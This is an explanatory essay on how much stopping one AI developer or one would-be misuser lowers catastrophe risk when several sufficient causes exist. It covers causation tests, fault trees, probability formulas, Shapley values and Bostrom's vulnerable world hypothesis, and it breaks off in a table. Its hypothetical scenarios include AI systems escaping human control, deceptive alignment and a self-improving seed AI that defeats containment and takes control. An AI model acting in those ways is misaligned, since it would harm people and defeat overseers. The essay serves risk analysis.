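# AI catastrophe with several sufficient causes: when stopping one developer or misuser changes the outcome

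## What it means for a catastrophe to have several sufficient causes

A catastrophe has several sufficient causes when more than one set of conditions is in place, or soon will be, and each is enough by itself to cause it. This comes up in debates about advanced AI because several companies and states are building similar systems at about the same time, and because many people who would misuse a dangerous capability may gain access to it. If one developer stops, or the police arrest one would-be attacker, the others remain. How much this reduces the risk depends on how the remaining causes relate to the one removed. Philosophers, lawyers, epidemiologists and safety engineers each have their own terms for that relation.

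Suppose that two developers, A and B, have each trained a system that would escape human control within hours of its release and kill a great many people. Unaware of each other's plans, both release their systems on the same morning, and the catastrophe follows. Lawyers would normally start with the but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. A's release fails the test because B's system would have done the same harm without it, and B's release fails for the same reason. The test therefore seems to imply that nobody caused the catastrophe, even though it would not have happened if both had held back.

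Courts do not accept this result, and they hold both people liable when two culpable people each do something sufficient for a harm. But liability is a separate question from what A's restraint would have achieved. (Whether making no difference excuses taking part is a moral question with its own literature.) The but-for test answers the practical question correctly, because A's restraint saves nobody if B releases anyway. An act can still be among the causes of an outcome even if its absence would have changed nothing.

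### Sufficient causes and their components

A sufficient cause is a set of conditions, called components, that together bring about an outcome. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use this model to explain how one disease can have many causes. For example, a short circuit beside a pile of dry rags is one sufficient cause of a house fire, and lightning striking a thatched roof is another. The short circuit and the rags are components of the first cause, and neither would start the fire without the other.

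The set has to be minimal. Gatto and Campbell (2010) write in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* that each component makes a necessary contribution to its own set. If any component is removed, that set is no longer sufficient, though other sets may be. Legal theorists used the same idea to build a replacement for the but-for test. Under their test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm, even if the harm would have happened without that set. A and B therefore both caused the catastrophe.

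Strictly speaking, a developer's decision to release a system is only one component of a sufficient cause. The other components include the system's capabilities, the failure of its safeguards and the absence of anyone able to shut it down in time. Calling the developer a sufficient cause is shorthand that assumes these are already in place, and it obscures the fact that two sufficient causes can share a component. If A's and B's systems would both do their damage through the same weakness in the power grid, repairing the grid would block both causes, while stopping A would block only one.

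### Two fires, two marksmen and five cigarettes

An outcome is overdetermined when two or more sufficient causes are complete at once, so that it would have happened without any one of them. In the standard example, two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, meet and burn it down together. The two developers who release on the same morning are another example.

In preemption, by contrast, one cause produces the outcome while another, which would otherwise have produced it, is cut off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins who agree that one of them will shoot a dictator. Both take aim, and one fires and hits. Her partner, seeing her pull the trigger, holds his fire. He is a backup cause, one that would bring about the outcome if the first cause were removed. Hardly anyone doubts that the first assassin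 killed the dictator and the second did not, even though the dictator would have died without her shot.

Both patterns defeat the but-for test because, as *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) states, intervening on any one of the candidate causes leaves the outcome unchanged. The paper adopts Halpern's repair, which allows the person applying the test to hold chosen facts at their actual values. If we hold fixed the fact that the second marksman never fired and remove the first shot, the dictator lives, so the first shot was a cause. This is a good way to find out who killed the dictator, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to stop, because the developer needs to know what the backup would do if they stopped.

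Backups also differ in how far along they are. The reserve marksman has not fired and might still lose his nerve. In another standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's then flies through the space where the bottle stood. Philosophers call the marksmen's case early preemption, because the backup process stops before the main one has finished. They call Billy's case late preemption, because only the breaking of the bottle stops the backup process. A company that would start a dangerous project only if the leader left the field resembles the reserve marksman. A company six months behind the leader, with its own system half trained, is closer to Billy. "Someone else would have done it" could be said of either company, but it is much more likely to be true of the second.

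People often confuse these two patterns with a third, in which there are several independent chances and no guarantee that any of them succeeds. Suppose five walkers each drop a lit cigarette in a dry wood. Usually nothing happens, but sometimes one cigarette starts a fire, and occasionally two do. Removing one walker always lowers the chance of a fire, though by less than that walker's own chance of starting one, because on some days another cigarette would have started a fire anyway. The philosopher David Lewis adapted the counterfactual idea to such cases. On his account, one event depends causally on another if the first event's chance would have been much lower without the second. Each walker might meet that standard if there were two of them, but probably none would if there were two hundred.

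How often several sufficient causes are completed together depends on whether they share components. Gatto and Campbell illustrate this with people already exposed to a cause of a disease. One route to the disease needs one further component, a second route needs two others, and each component is present in 40% of people. Both routes are then complete in 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of the exposed people. If the routes share a component, only two further components are needed to complete both, and the figure rises to 16%. Similarly, developers who all rely on the same mistaken theory of safety would fail together more often than developers who make their mistakes separately.

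Most AI cases combine backups with independent chances. Gatto and Campbell's analysis helps explain why exact overdetermination is rare. If two sufficient causes have no component in common, one is complete before the other. They finish together only if they share a component and it arrives last. Rival developers reach a given capability months or years apart, so if the first system to reach it causes a global disaster, the second arrives too late to cause it. One exception would be if thousands of people held copies of the same freely downloadable model and someone published the one missing step that makes it usable as a weapon. That step would complete many sufficient causes within the hour.

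The risk from each developer is a matter of chance because nobody knows whether any particular system now in development would cause a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that many of the proposed scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, and that each step from an initial failure to a permanent disaster needs its own argument. Realistically, then, a leading developer has some chance of causing disaster, and others follow at intervals with chances of their own. The same-morning case simplifies this by assuming that every developer is certain to cause disaster and that no time separates them.

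### The same structure as a fault tree

Safety engineers draw these relations as a fault tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the nuclear industry, where it was first used on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The analyst writes the unwanted outcome, called the "top event", at the top of the page and works down through the events that could combine to produce it. Logic gates join the levels. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs, while an AND gate needs all of them. A sufficient cause corresponds to a minimal cut set, which is a combination of events that produces the top event and includes no event that could be left out.

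Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for one type of disaster, in which a "seed AI" improves itself repeatedly until it far exceeds human intelligence and takes control. Six conditions near the top must all hold:

- Superintelligence is possible by this route.
- Someone creates a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the system safe goals fail.
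- The system does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

These conditions feed an AND gate, so reliably blocking any one of them prevents the catastrophe. Lower down, a seed AI could come from a novel design or from whole brain emulation (a working computer copy of a human brain), with a catch-all branch for anything else, so blocking brain emulation leaves novel designs open. Further down, five types of failure feed an explicit OR gate, and any one of them ruins a given line of work on safe goals: nobody attempts it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Fixing a faulty implementation therefore doesn't save the work if the theory is also wrong.

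Barrett and Baum wrote "AND/OR?" in places where they did not know which gate to draw. One such gate joins the failure of safety measures built in beforehand to the failure of measures taken while the system is improving itself. If either set of measures can keep the system's goals safe on its own, catastrophe requires both to fail, but if both sets are needed, one failure is enough. They assigned no probabilities.

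The tree's branches are technical routes, and it does not include rival developers. A reader could add developers A and B by drawing a separate tree for each, sharing only what they have in common (such as whether superintelligence is possible at all), and joining the trees with an OR gate at the top. It would be simpler to make A and B inputs to an OR gate under "Someone creates a seed AI", but that would leave out any difference in how well they contain their systems. With separate trees, A's restraint removes only A's tree, while a method for making goals safe blocks both trees if both developers adopt it.

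If a catastrophe has only two possible causes, A and B, and each is certain to produce it, removing just one prevents 0% of catastrophes because the other still produces them, while removing both prevents 100%.

Fault trees have two limits here. First, an ordinary OR gate gives the same output whether its inputs come true together or years apart, so the diagram cannot distinguish overdetermination from preemption. Second, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the classical method assumes that people can specify the ways of failing in advance, which holds much better for a reactor than for general-purpose AI in an open-ended environment. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies a related diagram, the bow-tie, to humans losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. The causes it lists include deceptive alignment (a system that only appears to share its makers'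 aims) and rapid self-improvement. Such a list may be incomplete, and an analyst who misses a cause that could produce the event without the others will overstate how much removing the listed causes would help.

### How the description of the outcome changes the answer

Whether an outcome is overdetermined depends on how one describes it. Suppose A's system is certain to cause a catastrophe in 2028, and B's is certain to cause one in 2035 if the world survives until then. A catastrophe by 2040 happens whether or not A holds back, but the 2028 catastrophe happens only if A goes ahead. If A holds back, catastrophe comes seven years later.

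Lawyers have tried to rescue the but-for test by describing the harm in finer detail. Under the commentary to the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal statutes, the question is whether the particular harm would have occurred exactly as it did without the defendant's act. In preemption cases, courts can add a rule that a cause must make its effect happen earlier. But with enough detail, everything becomes a cause of everything else, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Lewis had a similar worry. A poison works more slowly on a full stomach, so if the death is described in the finest detail, the victim's dinner helped to cause it.

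Jonathan Bennett's example of a forest fire is closer to the situation of a developer who holds back. Rain in December delays a fire that would have broken out in January, and the forest burns in February. Intuitively, the rain caused the delay but not the fire. A's restraint likewise delays the catastrophe without preventing it, and how much the delay helps depends on what people do with the extra time.

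Epidemiologists handle the same difficulty with two counts. The first includes everyone for whom the exposure was necessary for the disease to occur when it did. The second, smaller count includes only those who would otherwise have stayed healthy until the end of the study. Gatto and Campbell explain that the people included only in the first count would later have completed some other sufficient cause, and that this redundancy can make a true cause look like no cause. The length of the study matters for A in the same way, because A's restraint prevents the catastrophe if the end date is 2030 but not if it is 2040. A claim that stopping one developer "would change nothing" therefore needs to specify a date.

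Whether a catastrophe has several sufficient causes also depends on how the harm is described. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may survive, even comfortably, without any real influence over the future. If A's system would kill everyone and B's would leave humanity alive but powerless, each is sufficient for an existential catastrophe, but only A's is sufficient for extinction.

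## How much the risk falls when one source is removed

Suppose five developers are each building a system that might cause a catastrophe. One is thinking of withdrawing, and the other four will carry on as before. The removal effect is the fall in the probability of catastrophe when one source of risk is removed and the others stay the same. It depends on how likely each developer is to cause a catastrophe and on whether they tend to fail together.

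### Independent sources

The calculation is easiest when the risks are independent, so that finding one system to be dangerous gives no information about the others. Let p₁ be the chance that the first developer's system would cause a catastrophe by some chosen date if no other system got there first, p₂ the same chance for the second developer, and so on up to pₙ. The world escapes only if every system turns out harmless. The chance of that is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and the total risk is the remainder:

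total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is a fault tree's OR gate with probabilities attached. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls such a model disjunctive and notes that the disaster is at least as likely as each condition alone.

If developer i withdraws, the factor (1 − pᵢ) drops out of the product. Subtracting the new total from the old one gives:

removal effect of i = pᵢ × the product of (1 − pⱼ) over all the other developers j

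The removal effect is the developer's own risk multiplied by the chance that nobody else causes a catastrophe. This equals the probability that the developer is pivotal, meaning that its choice alone settles the outcome, which happens only when its own system is dangerous and all the others are harmless. The results below are for five developers who all run the same risk.

| Each developer's risk | Total risk with five | Total risk with four | Removal effect | Removal effect as a share of the developer's own risk |
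|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0490 | 0.0394 | 0.0096 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 0.410 | 0.344 | 0.066 | 66% |
| 0.9 | 0.99999 | 0.9999 | 0.00009 | 0.01% |

If each developer has a 0.01 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that any of the other four causes one is less than 4%, so one developer's withdrawal lowers the total risk by almost the full 0.01. If each has a 0.9 chance, withdrawing helps only if the other four systems all turn out harmless, which has a chance of one in ten thousand.

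As the technology becomes more dangerous, the removal effect rises and then falls. With five equal developers, it peaks at about 0.082, when each runs a risk of 0.2. Someone who thinks every developer's risk is well above 0.2 is more worried than someone who puts it at 0.2, but should expect a single withdrawal to reduce the total risk by less.

Developers may not be equally dangerous. If one careless developer runs a risk of 0.5 and four careful ones run 0.01 each, the total is 0.52. The total falls by 0.48 if the careless developer withdraws, but by only 0.0049 if a careful one does, which is about half the reduction if all five were careful. The product includes every other source, so it can also become tiny when many people could misuse the same capability, even if each is unlikely to do so.

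### Why later withdrawals are worth more

Suppose now that the five developers at a risk of 0.9 withdraw one after another. The total risk falls by these amounts:

| Change in the number of developers | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|
| Five to four | 0.00009 |
| Four to three | 0.0009 |
| Three to two | 0.009 |
| Two to one | 0.09 |
| One to none | 0.9 |

Each withdrawal lowers the risk ten times as much as the one before it, because the previous withdrawal removed a source that had a 90% chance of causing the catastrophe anyway. In general, if each source has probability p of causing the catastrophe, each withdrawal lowers the risk 1/(1 − p) times as much as the one before. When p is 0.01, the reductions are nearly equal, rising only from 0.0096 to 0.01.

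An agreement among very dangerous developers therefore removes most of the risk only when the last one joins. If four of the five sign, the risk falls by just under 0.1, to 0.9. The first four signatures still matter, because without them the fifth developer's withdrawal would barely reduce the risk.

People find this kind of arithmetic difficult. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) studied it with 2,072 participants in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*. In their first experiment, each participant played the director of an organisation with $100 million to divide among projects to prevent three independent disasters. They saw how likely each disaster was and how much the money would lower that likelihood, and they had to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen.

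The best way to split money between disasters depends on the chance of surviving each one divided by how much that chance improves per dollar spent. The lower this ratio is for a disaster, the more money should go to it. For example, if the chance of surviving one disaster is 4% and the chance of surviving another is 40%, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%. The chance of surviving both starts at 1.6% and rises to 3.6% in the first case and 3.2% in the second.

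The participants correctly gave more to disasters whose risk could be reduced cheaply. But they spread their budgets too evenly, giving too little to the disasters they were least likely to survive. They did this even when the problem was presented in terms of survival. Some of the risks in these tasks were enormous, and the error matters less when every risk is small. If the chances of surviving two disasters are 90% and 99%, a given improvement to the lower chance is worth only 10% more than the same improvement to the higher one.

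### When developers share the same unknown

It is often wrong to assume that developers fail independently, because their failures can have the same cause. Suppose nobody knows whether alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend) is hard, and there is a 0.3 chance that it is. If it is hard, every developer fails and any one of their systems would cause a catastrophe. Otherwise, every developer succeeds.

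The total risk is then 0.3 as long as at least one of the five developers remains, and it falls to zero only when the last one withdraws.

Five independent developers would produce the same total risk of 0.3 if each had a risk of about 0.069, and one withdrawal would then cut the total to 0.248. In the shared case, one withdrawal would not reduce the risk, because whenever a catastrophe happens, any one of the five developers would have been enough to cause it. The 0.7 chance of avoiding catastrophe in that case is the chance that nobody's system is dangerous. Someone who knows only that the total risk is 30% cannot tell which of these situations the world is in.

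Each developer has a 0.3 chance of failing, so in the shared case the formula for independent risks would put the total risk at 0.83 and the effect of removing one developer at 0.072. The true figures are 0.3 and zero. A more general formula multiplies a developer's own risk by the chance that all the others are harmless *given that this developer's system is dangerous*. That chance is zero in the shared case, so the general formula correctly gives a removal effect of zero.

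Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use conditional probabilities in a similar way to estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity. They describe four layers of protection:

- Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

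Humanity survives if any one of the four layers works. The chance of destruction is therefore the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that all the previous layers have failed. This comes to 6.25% if each layer has a 50% chance of working, and about 66% if each has a 10% chance.

The same method works for a series of developers. The chance that all of them are harmless is the chance that the first is harmless, multiplied by the chance that each later one is harmless given that all the earlier ones were. With a shared unknown, the product is 0.7 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1, because the first success would prove that alignment is easy. If the developers are independent, every later factor stays at about 0.93, because the first success is no evidence about the rest.

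Most real cases would lie somewhere between the two. Among the failures Barrett and Baum list, a wrong theory could ruin every project that relies on it, while a coding error may affect only one. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a shared theory is wrong, in which case every developer fails. If the theory is right, each developer still has an independent 0.05 chance of failing. The total risk is then 0.458 with five developers and 0.430 with four. Removing one developer lowers the risk by about 0.029, all of it from the developers' separate mistakes. Each developer's overall risk is 0.335, and treating these risks as independent would give a reduction of 0.066, more than twice the correct figure.

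Doubt about the size of the risk also acts as a shared unknown. Suppose someone thinks every developer's risk is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.9, with the same value applying to all of them. The total risk is then 0.52. The correct way to find the removal effect is to calculate it for each possibility and average the results, which gives 0.0048. Averaging the two risks first gives 0.455 for each developer and a removal effect of 0.040, about eight times the correct figure. This overstates the effect because it replaces two possibilities in which one developer's withdrawal does little with an intermediate one in which it would do more.

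Shared failure makes a single developer's withdrawal less useful, but it can be an advantage for a safeguard to work or fail for all developers together. Suppose the five developers, each with a risk of 0.9, adopt a safeguard with a 50% chance of working. If it either works for all of them or fails for all of them, the total risk falls from nearly 1 to 0.5. If it works or fails independently for each developer, each one's risk falls to 0.45 and the total is still 0.95. When several developers are each very likely to cause a disaster, a common safeguard of this kind reduces the total risk far more than the withdrawal of any one of them.

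### Delay when the end is certain

Even if a catastrophe is bound to happen eventually, one can calculate how long a developer's withdrawal would delay it. Suppose that each of the five developers will eventually complete a system that is certain to cause a catastrophe, and that each does so at a constant rate of 0.2 a year, meaning that its chance of finishing in the next month is the same however long it has been working. One developer working alone would take five years on average. Five have a combined rate of 1 a year, so the expected wait for the first such system is one year. Four have a combined rate of 0.8 a year, so the expected wait is 1.25 years. One withdrawal therefore delays the catastrophe by three months on average.

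That average combines two possibilities. The developer who withdraws had a one-in-five chance of being first, in which case its withdrawal delays the date until the next arrival, 1.25 years later on average. The other four times out of five, another developer would have finished first anyway, so the date doesn't move. The average delay is therefore one fifth of 1.25 years, or 0.25 years.

Later withdrawals delay the catastrophe more than earlier ones, just as they reduce its probability more. Going from four developers to three adds five months to the expected wait, from three to two adds ten months, and from two to one adds two and a half years. Removing the last developer prevents the catastrophe.

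Here too, the removal effect depends on the date chosen. After one year, the chance that a catastrophe has happened is 63% with five developers and 55% with four. After five years the figures are 99.3% and 98.2%, and after ten years both are above 99.9%. The withdrawal therefore lowers the risk by eight percentage points at one year and by almost nothing at ten. The three months is the gap between the two curves, added up over all dates.

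The assumption of constant rates is crude, because developers make progress and some are ahead of others. If they were certain to finish in a known order, the leader's withdrawal would delay the catastrophe by the whole gap between the leader and the runner-up, and any other developer's withdrawal would not delay it. If all five were waiting for the same scientific breakthrough and could act on it at once, they would finish together, and one withdrawal would cause almost no delay. The real gaps between developers have to be measured.

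Cappelen and colleagues write in a footnote that if every route to survival fails, people should strive for longer rather than shorter timelines. A three-month delay gives everybody three more months of life, which is a large benefit by any ordinary standard. Delay also helps to prevent the catastrophe if people might use the time to find a solution. Suppose that somebody will discover a safeguard that protects against every developer's system, and that discovery comes at a constant rate of 0.1 a year. With five developers, the chance that catastrophe comes before the safeguard is 1/1.1, or about 91%. With four, it is 0.8/0.9, or about 89%. One developer's withdrawal therefore prevents a catastrophe about 2% of the time, whereas it would never prevent one if no safeguard were possible.

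### Measures that give a redundant cause a share

If five developers are each certain to cause a catastrophe, their removal effects add up to zero, although the total risk is 1. At a risk of 0.9 each, the five removal effects add up to 0.00045 out of a total risk of 0.99999. The sum is less than the total risk because it includes only the cases in which exactly one system is dangerous, and cases in which several are dangerous are far more common.

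The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for cooperative games, divides up the whole total. To find it, imagine the developers entering the field one at a time in some order, and note how much each one raises the risk on arrival. Then average each developer's contribution over all possible orders. If v(S) is the risk when only the developers in group S go ahead, and |S| is the number of developers in that group, then:

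Shapley value of i = the sum, over every group S that leaves out i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

The exclamation marks stand for factorials, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second is the removal effect i would have if S were the only other developers.

If five developers are each certain to cause a catastrophe, the first to enter raises the risk from zero to one and the rest add nothing. Each developer comes first in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of one fifth.

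At a risk of 0.9, the Shapley value is the average of the five falls in the table of successive withdrawals. It is almost exactly 0.2, while the removal effect is only 0.00009. At a risk of 0.01, the Shapley value is 0.0098 and the removal effect is 0.0096. The two measures nearly agree when redundancy is rare and differ more as it becomes common. In the case of the shared unknown, each developer's Shapley value is 0.06 and its removal effect is zero.

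Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, developed a different measure for events that have already happened. The legal test for a necessary element in a sufficient set returns only a yes or a no, and so does the definition of causation that Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares with it. Chockler and Halpern wanted to distinguish a voter in an 11–0 election from a voter in a 6–5 election, since both helped to cause the victory but only the second was decisive. They define the degree of responsibility as:

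degree of responsibility = 1/(1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different before the outcome depended on the act. An act that did not cause the outcome has a degree of 0. In a 6–5 election, each of the winner's voters is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In an 11–0 election, five other people would have had to vote the other way before one voter's choice was decisive, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6. If five developers are each sufficient to cause the catastrophe, the other four would have had to hold back before the fifth one's choice mattered, so k is 4 and the degree is 1/5, the same as the Shapley value.

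The measures agree in this example only by coincidence. They give different results if all five developers still go ahead but the number needed for the catastrophe changes.

| What the catastrophe requires | Removal effect of each developer | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Any three of the five | 0 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| All five | 1 | 1/5 | 1 |

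The Shapley value is one fifth in every row because the developers are interchangeable and each gets an equal share of a total of one. So it doesn't show whether a developer could prevent the catastrophe by withdrawing alone. The degree of responsibility is more useful here, since it equals 1 exactly when the act passes the but-for test. Any value between 0 and 1 means that withdrawing alone would have changed nothing. Such a value measures how far the developer was from being decisive, so a degree of one fifth does not mean that withdrawing would have reduced the risk by 20%.

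The two measures also treat backup causes differently. When Suzy's rock breaks the bottle and Billy's arrives too late, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy zero. The Shapley value gives the backup some credit too. *Shapley values* (Sempere 2019) describes a case in which the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bednets. If it hadn't, Britain's aid department would have spent $500,000 on them, money it could use for nothing else. The foundation's spending made a difference of $500,000 and the department made none, but their Shapley values are $750,000 and $250,000. The department's value is the average over the two possible orders, since it adds $500,000 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second.

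The degree of responsibility does not depend on how many routes to the outcome a party belongs to. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example in which players 1 and 3 are jointly responsible for an outcome, and so are players 2 and 3. All three get a degree of 1/2, even though player 3 is in both pairs. In an AI version of this example, player 3 could be the only supplier of a chip that two rival developers need. If the supplier and either developer are together enough for a catastrophe, the supplier's Shapley value is 2/3 and each developer's is 1/6. These values better reflect the effect of stopping each party, since stopping the supplier prevents the catastrophe and stopping one developer does not. Even so, 1/6 overstates the effect of a single developer's withdrawal, which would not reduce the risk at all.

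Chockler and Halpern added a measure of blame for people who do not know what their act will do. It is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting, averaged over the possibilities. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle is loaded, the others contain blanks, and nobody knows which is loaded. The man with the loaded rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the rest have zero, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, which is also the chance that one man would save the prisoner by refusing to fire.

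Those two numbers differ if two rifles are loaded instead of one, both bullets strike at the same moment, and either would kill. Each man then has a 2/10 chance of holding a loaded rifle, and a responsibility of 1/2 if he does, so his blame is still 1/10. But his chance of saving the prisoner by refusing falls to zero. A developer that doesn't know whether its system is dangerous, and has rivals in the same position, could likewise bear as much blame as before while its restraint reduces the risk less.

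These measures may describe well how people think about fault. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports research finding that the degree of responsibility matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave a person's intentions and alternatives out of their definitions, though they say both seem necessary for settling moral questions. A developer also has to compare its alternatives when it decides whether to stop.

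### Should a developer maximise its Shapley value?

Sempere thinks that the Shapley value can guide decisions as well as divide credit. In one of his examples, ten people each copy GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and make it freely available. The damage is 10 million units, and the first release does all of it. The damage would still have happened if any one of them had not released the model, so the counterfactual measure assigns no harm to anyone, while the Shapley value assigns 1 million units to each person.

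His main argument is that people who each try to maximise their own counterfactual impact can get a worse result overall. Suppose two donors, Alice and Bob, have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units, or each fund a separate project worth 10. If they choose the joint project, they can each claim an impact of 15, because it needs both donations. Each may therefore prefer it, even though the separate projects would produce 20 units in total. Their Shapley values would be 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so donors who maximise Shapley value would choose the separate projects.

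Counterfactual reasoning can leave Alice and Bob in the worse arrangement, but it doesn't force them into it. If Bob is paying for his own project, Alice does best by paying for hers. But if each expects the other to support the joint project, neither can do better by being the only one to leave. They need to change their plans together, and the Shapley value is useful because it doesn't treat either plan as fixed.

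Critics have replied that this is a mistake when one of the plans is already settled. If Bob has paid his $1,000 to the joint project and cannot get it back, Alice can add 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding something else. If she compared her simple Shapley share of 7.5 with 10, she would choose the smaller benefit.

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised the same problem for an older idea, the "share of the total" view, using a rescue example retold in Philosophy Now. A hundred miners are trapped, and the weight of four people on a platform will raise the lift and save them all. Four others are ready to do it. You could join them as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. If you divide the hundred lives by five, your share for joining is twenty, which is more than ten, but joining saves nobody and leaves the ten to die. Five interchangeable rescuers would also have Shapley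 values of twenty each, so using the Shapley value naively would lead you to the same mistake.

Defenders answer that this misapplies the method. If Bob's payment is fixed, they say, only Alice's decision should enter the calculation, and her Shapley value for completing the joint project is the full 15. This is a fair answer, but in giving it, defenders concede the critics' point about what to do when others will not change course. As Sempere notes, the Shapley value with only one agent is the counterfactual value. In the case of the five developers, treating the other four as fixed makes the Shapley value equal to the removal effect.

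The remaining disagreement is about how often other people's choices are fixed. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* defends the Shapley value as the right tool where people cooperate, and argues that most of the world broadly shares the goals of those trying to do good, even if its priorities differ. Defenders of the Shapley value also point out that large donors adjust their giving each year to what the others gave the year before, so a decision that looks fixed this year may change the next. Rival AI companies also deal with one another repeatedly, but they have much less of a common purpose than two charities fighting malaria.

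In a last example, each of the five developers is certain to cause a catastrophe if it goes ahead. Each can either withdraw or go ahead and pay for a defence that lowers the risk from some unrelated danger by 0.05. A developer using the Shapley value would credit its withdrawal with preventing one fifth of a catastrophe, so it would withdraw. If the other four go ahead regardless, withdrawing prevents nothing and gives up the 0.05 reduction in the other risk. But if all five decide together, their joint withdrawal prevents a certain catastrophe, which is worth far more than their five defences combined.

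## Many would-be misusers of the same capability

A catastrophe could also come from people who use somebody else's system to do harm. Few organisations can afford to build a leading AI model, and everyone knows roughly who they are. Would-be misusers could number in the thousands, and the police may not hear of them until they act. Arresting one does nothing to stop a stranger who has the same idea. But misusers don't build the capability themselves, so they depend on the companies that make the models and, for a physical attack, on the firms that sell materials and equipment.

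Each attack needs a willing person, the know-how and the materials. If every attacker gets the know-how or the materials from the same source, closing that source stops them all, including the ones nobody has identified.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom presents an "easy nukes" thought experiment, in which a nuclear bomb can be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. If a government in Bostrom's scenario suppressed the discovery, scientists elsewhere would make it again, and the ingredients would be too common to confiscate. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen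 would destroy many cities.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He considers the hypothesis open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

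The hypothesis covers several kinds of danger, including arms races between states. The danger from misuse rests on Bostrom's view that for any act, however immoral or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and cannot be deterred, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

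Would-be misusers are dangerous only if they have the means. The number needed to devastate civilisation depends on how much harm each could do. If each could destroy one city, it might take hundreds. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one group would be enough, even if the work took five semi-skilled people a year.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend, whether with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking. This is a good reply to people who say the trend is already under way. It is weaker against Bostrom, whose hypothesis concerns technologies that may not exist yet, although that also makes the hypothesis hard to test. Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy, just as lawyers say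 that "bad cases make bad law".

Even if the residual exists, few of its members may be able to act. Someone who wants to kill millions may be less likely than average to hold a team together for a year without being noticed. Still, organised and well-funded groups can have the motive. Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. But he also notes that no non-state group is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon, so motive and money have not been enough to get one so far.

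Other critics object mainly to the remedy. Bostrom says that to stop every individual attacker, states would need to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anybody who starts preparing an attack. He sketches a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones that software monitors in real time. A government with that power could do great harm, and might turn some of its citizens into the enemies it was looking for. Bostrom acknowledges serious potential downsides and says that he leaves most of them out of his paper.

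### A saturated pool of attackers

Suppose that 1,000 people have the means to cause a catastrophe and that each has an independent 1% chance of doing so in a given year. The formula for independent risks gives these results:

| Change | People with the means | Each one's yearly chance | Chance of at least one attack in the year | Average number of attacks in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1% | 0.99996 | 10 |
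| The police arrest one person | 999 | 1% | 0.99996 | 9.99 |
| The police arrest half | 500 | 1% | 0.993 | 5 |
| The police arrest 99% | 10 | 1% | 0.096 | 0.1 |
| Each person's chance falls to a hundredth | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.095 | 0.1 |

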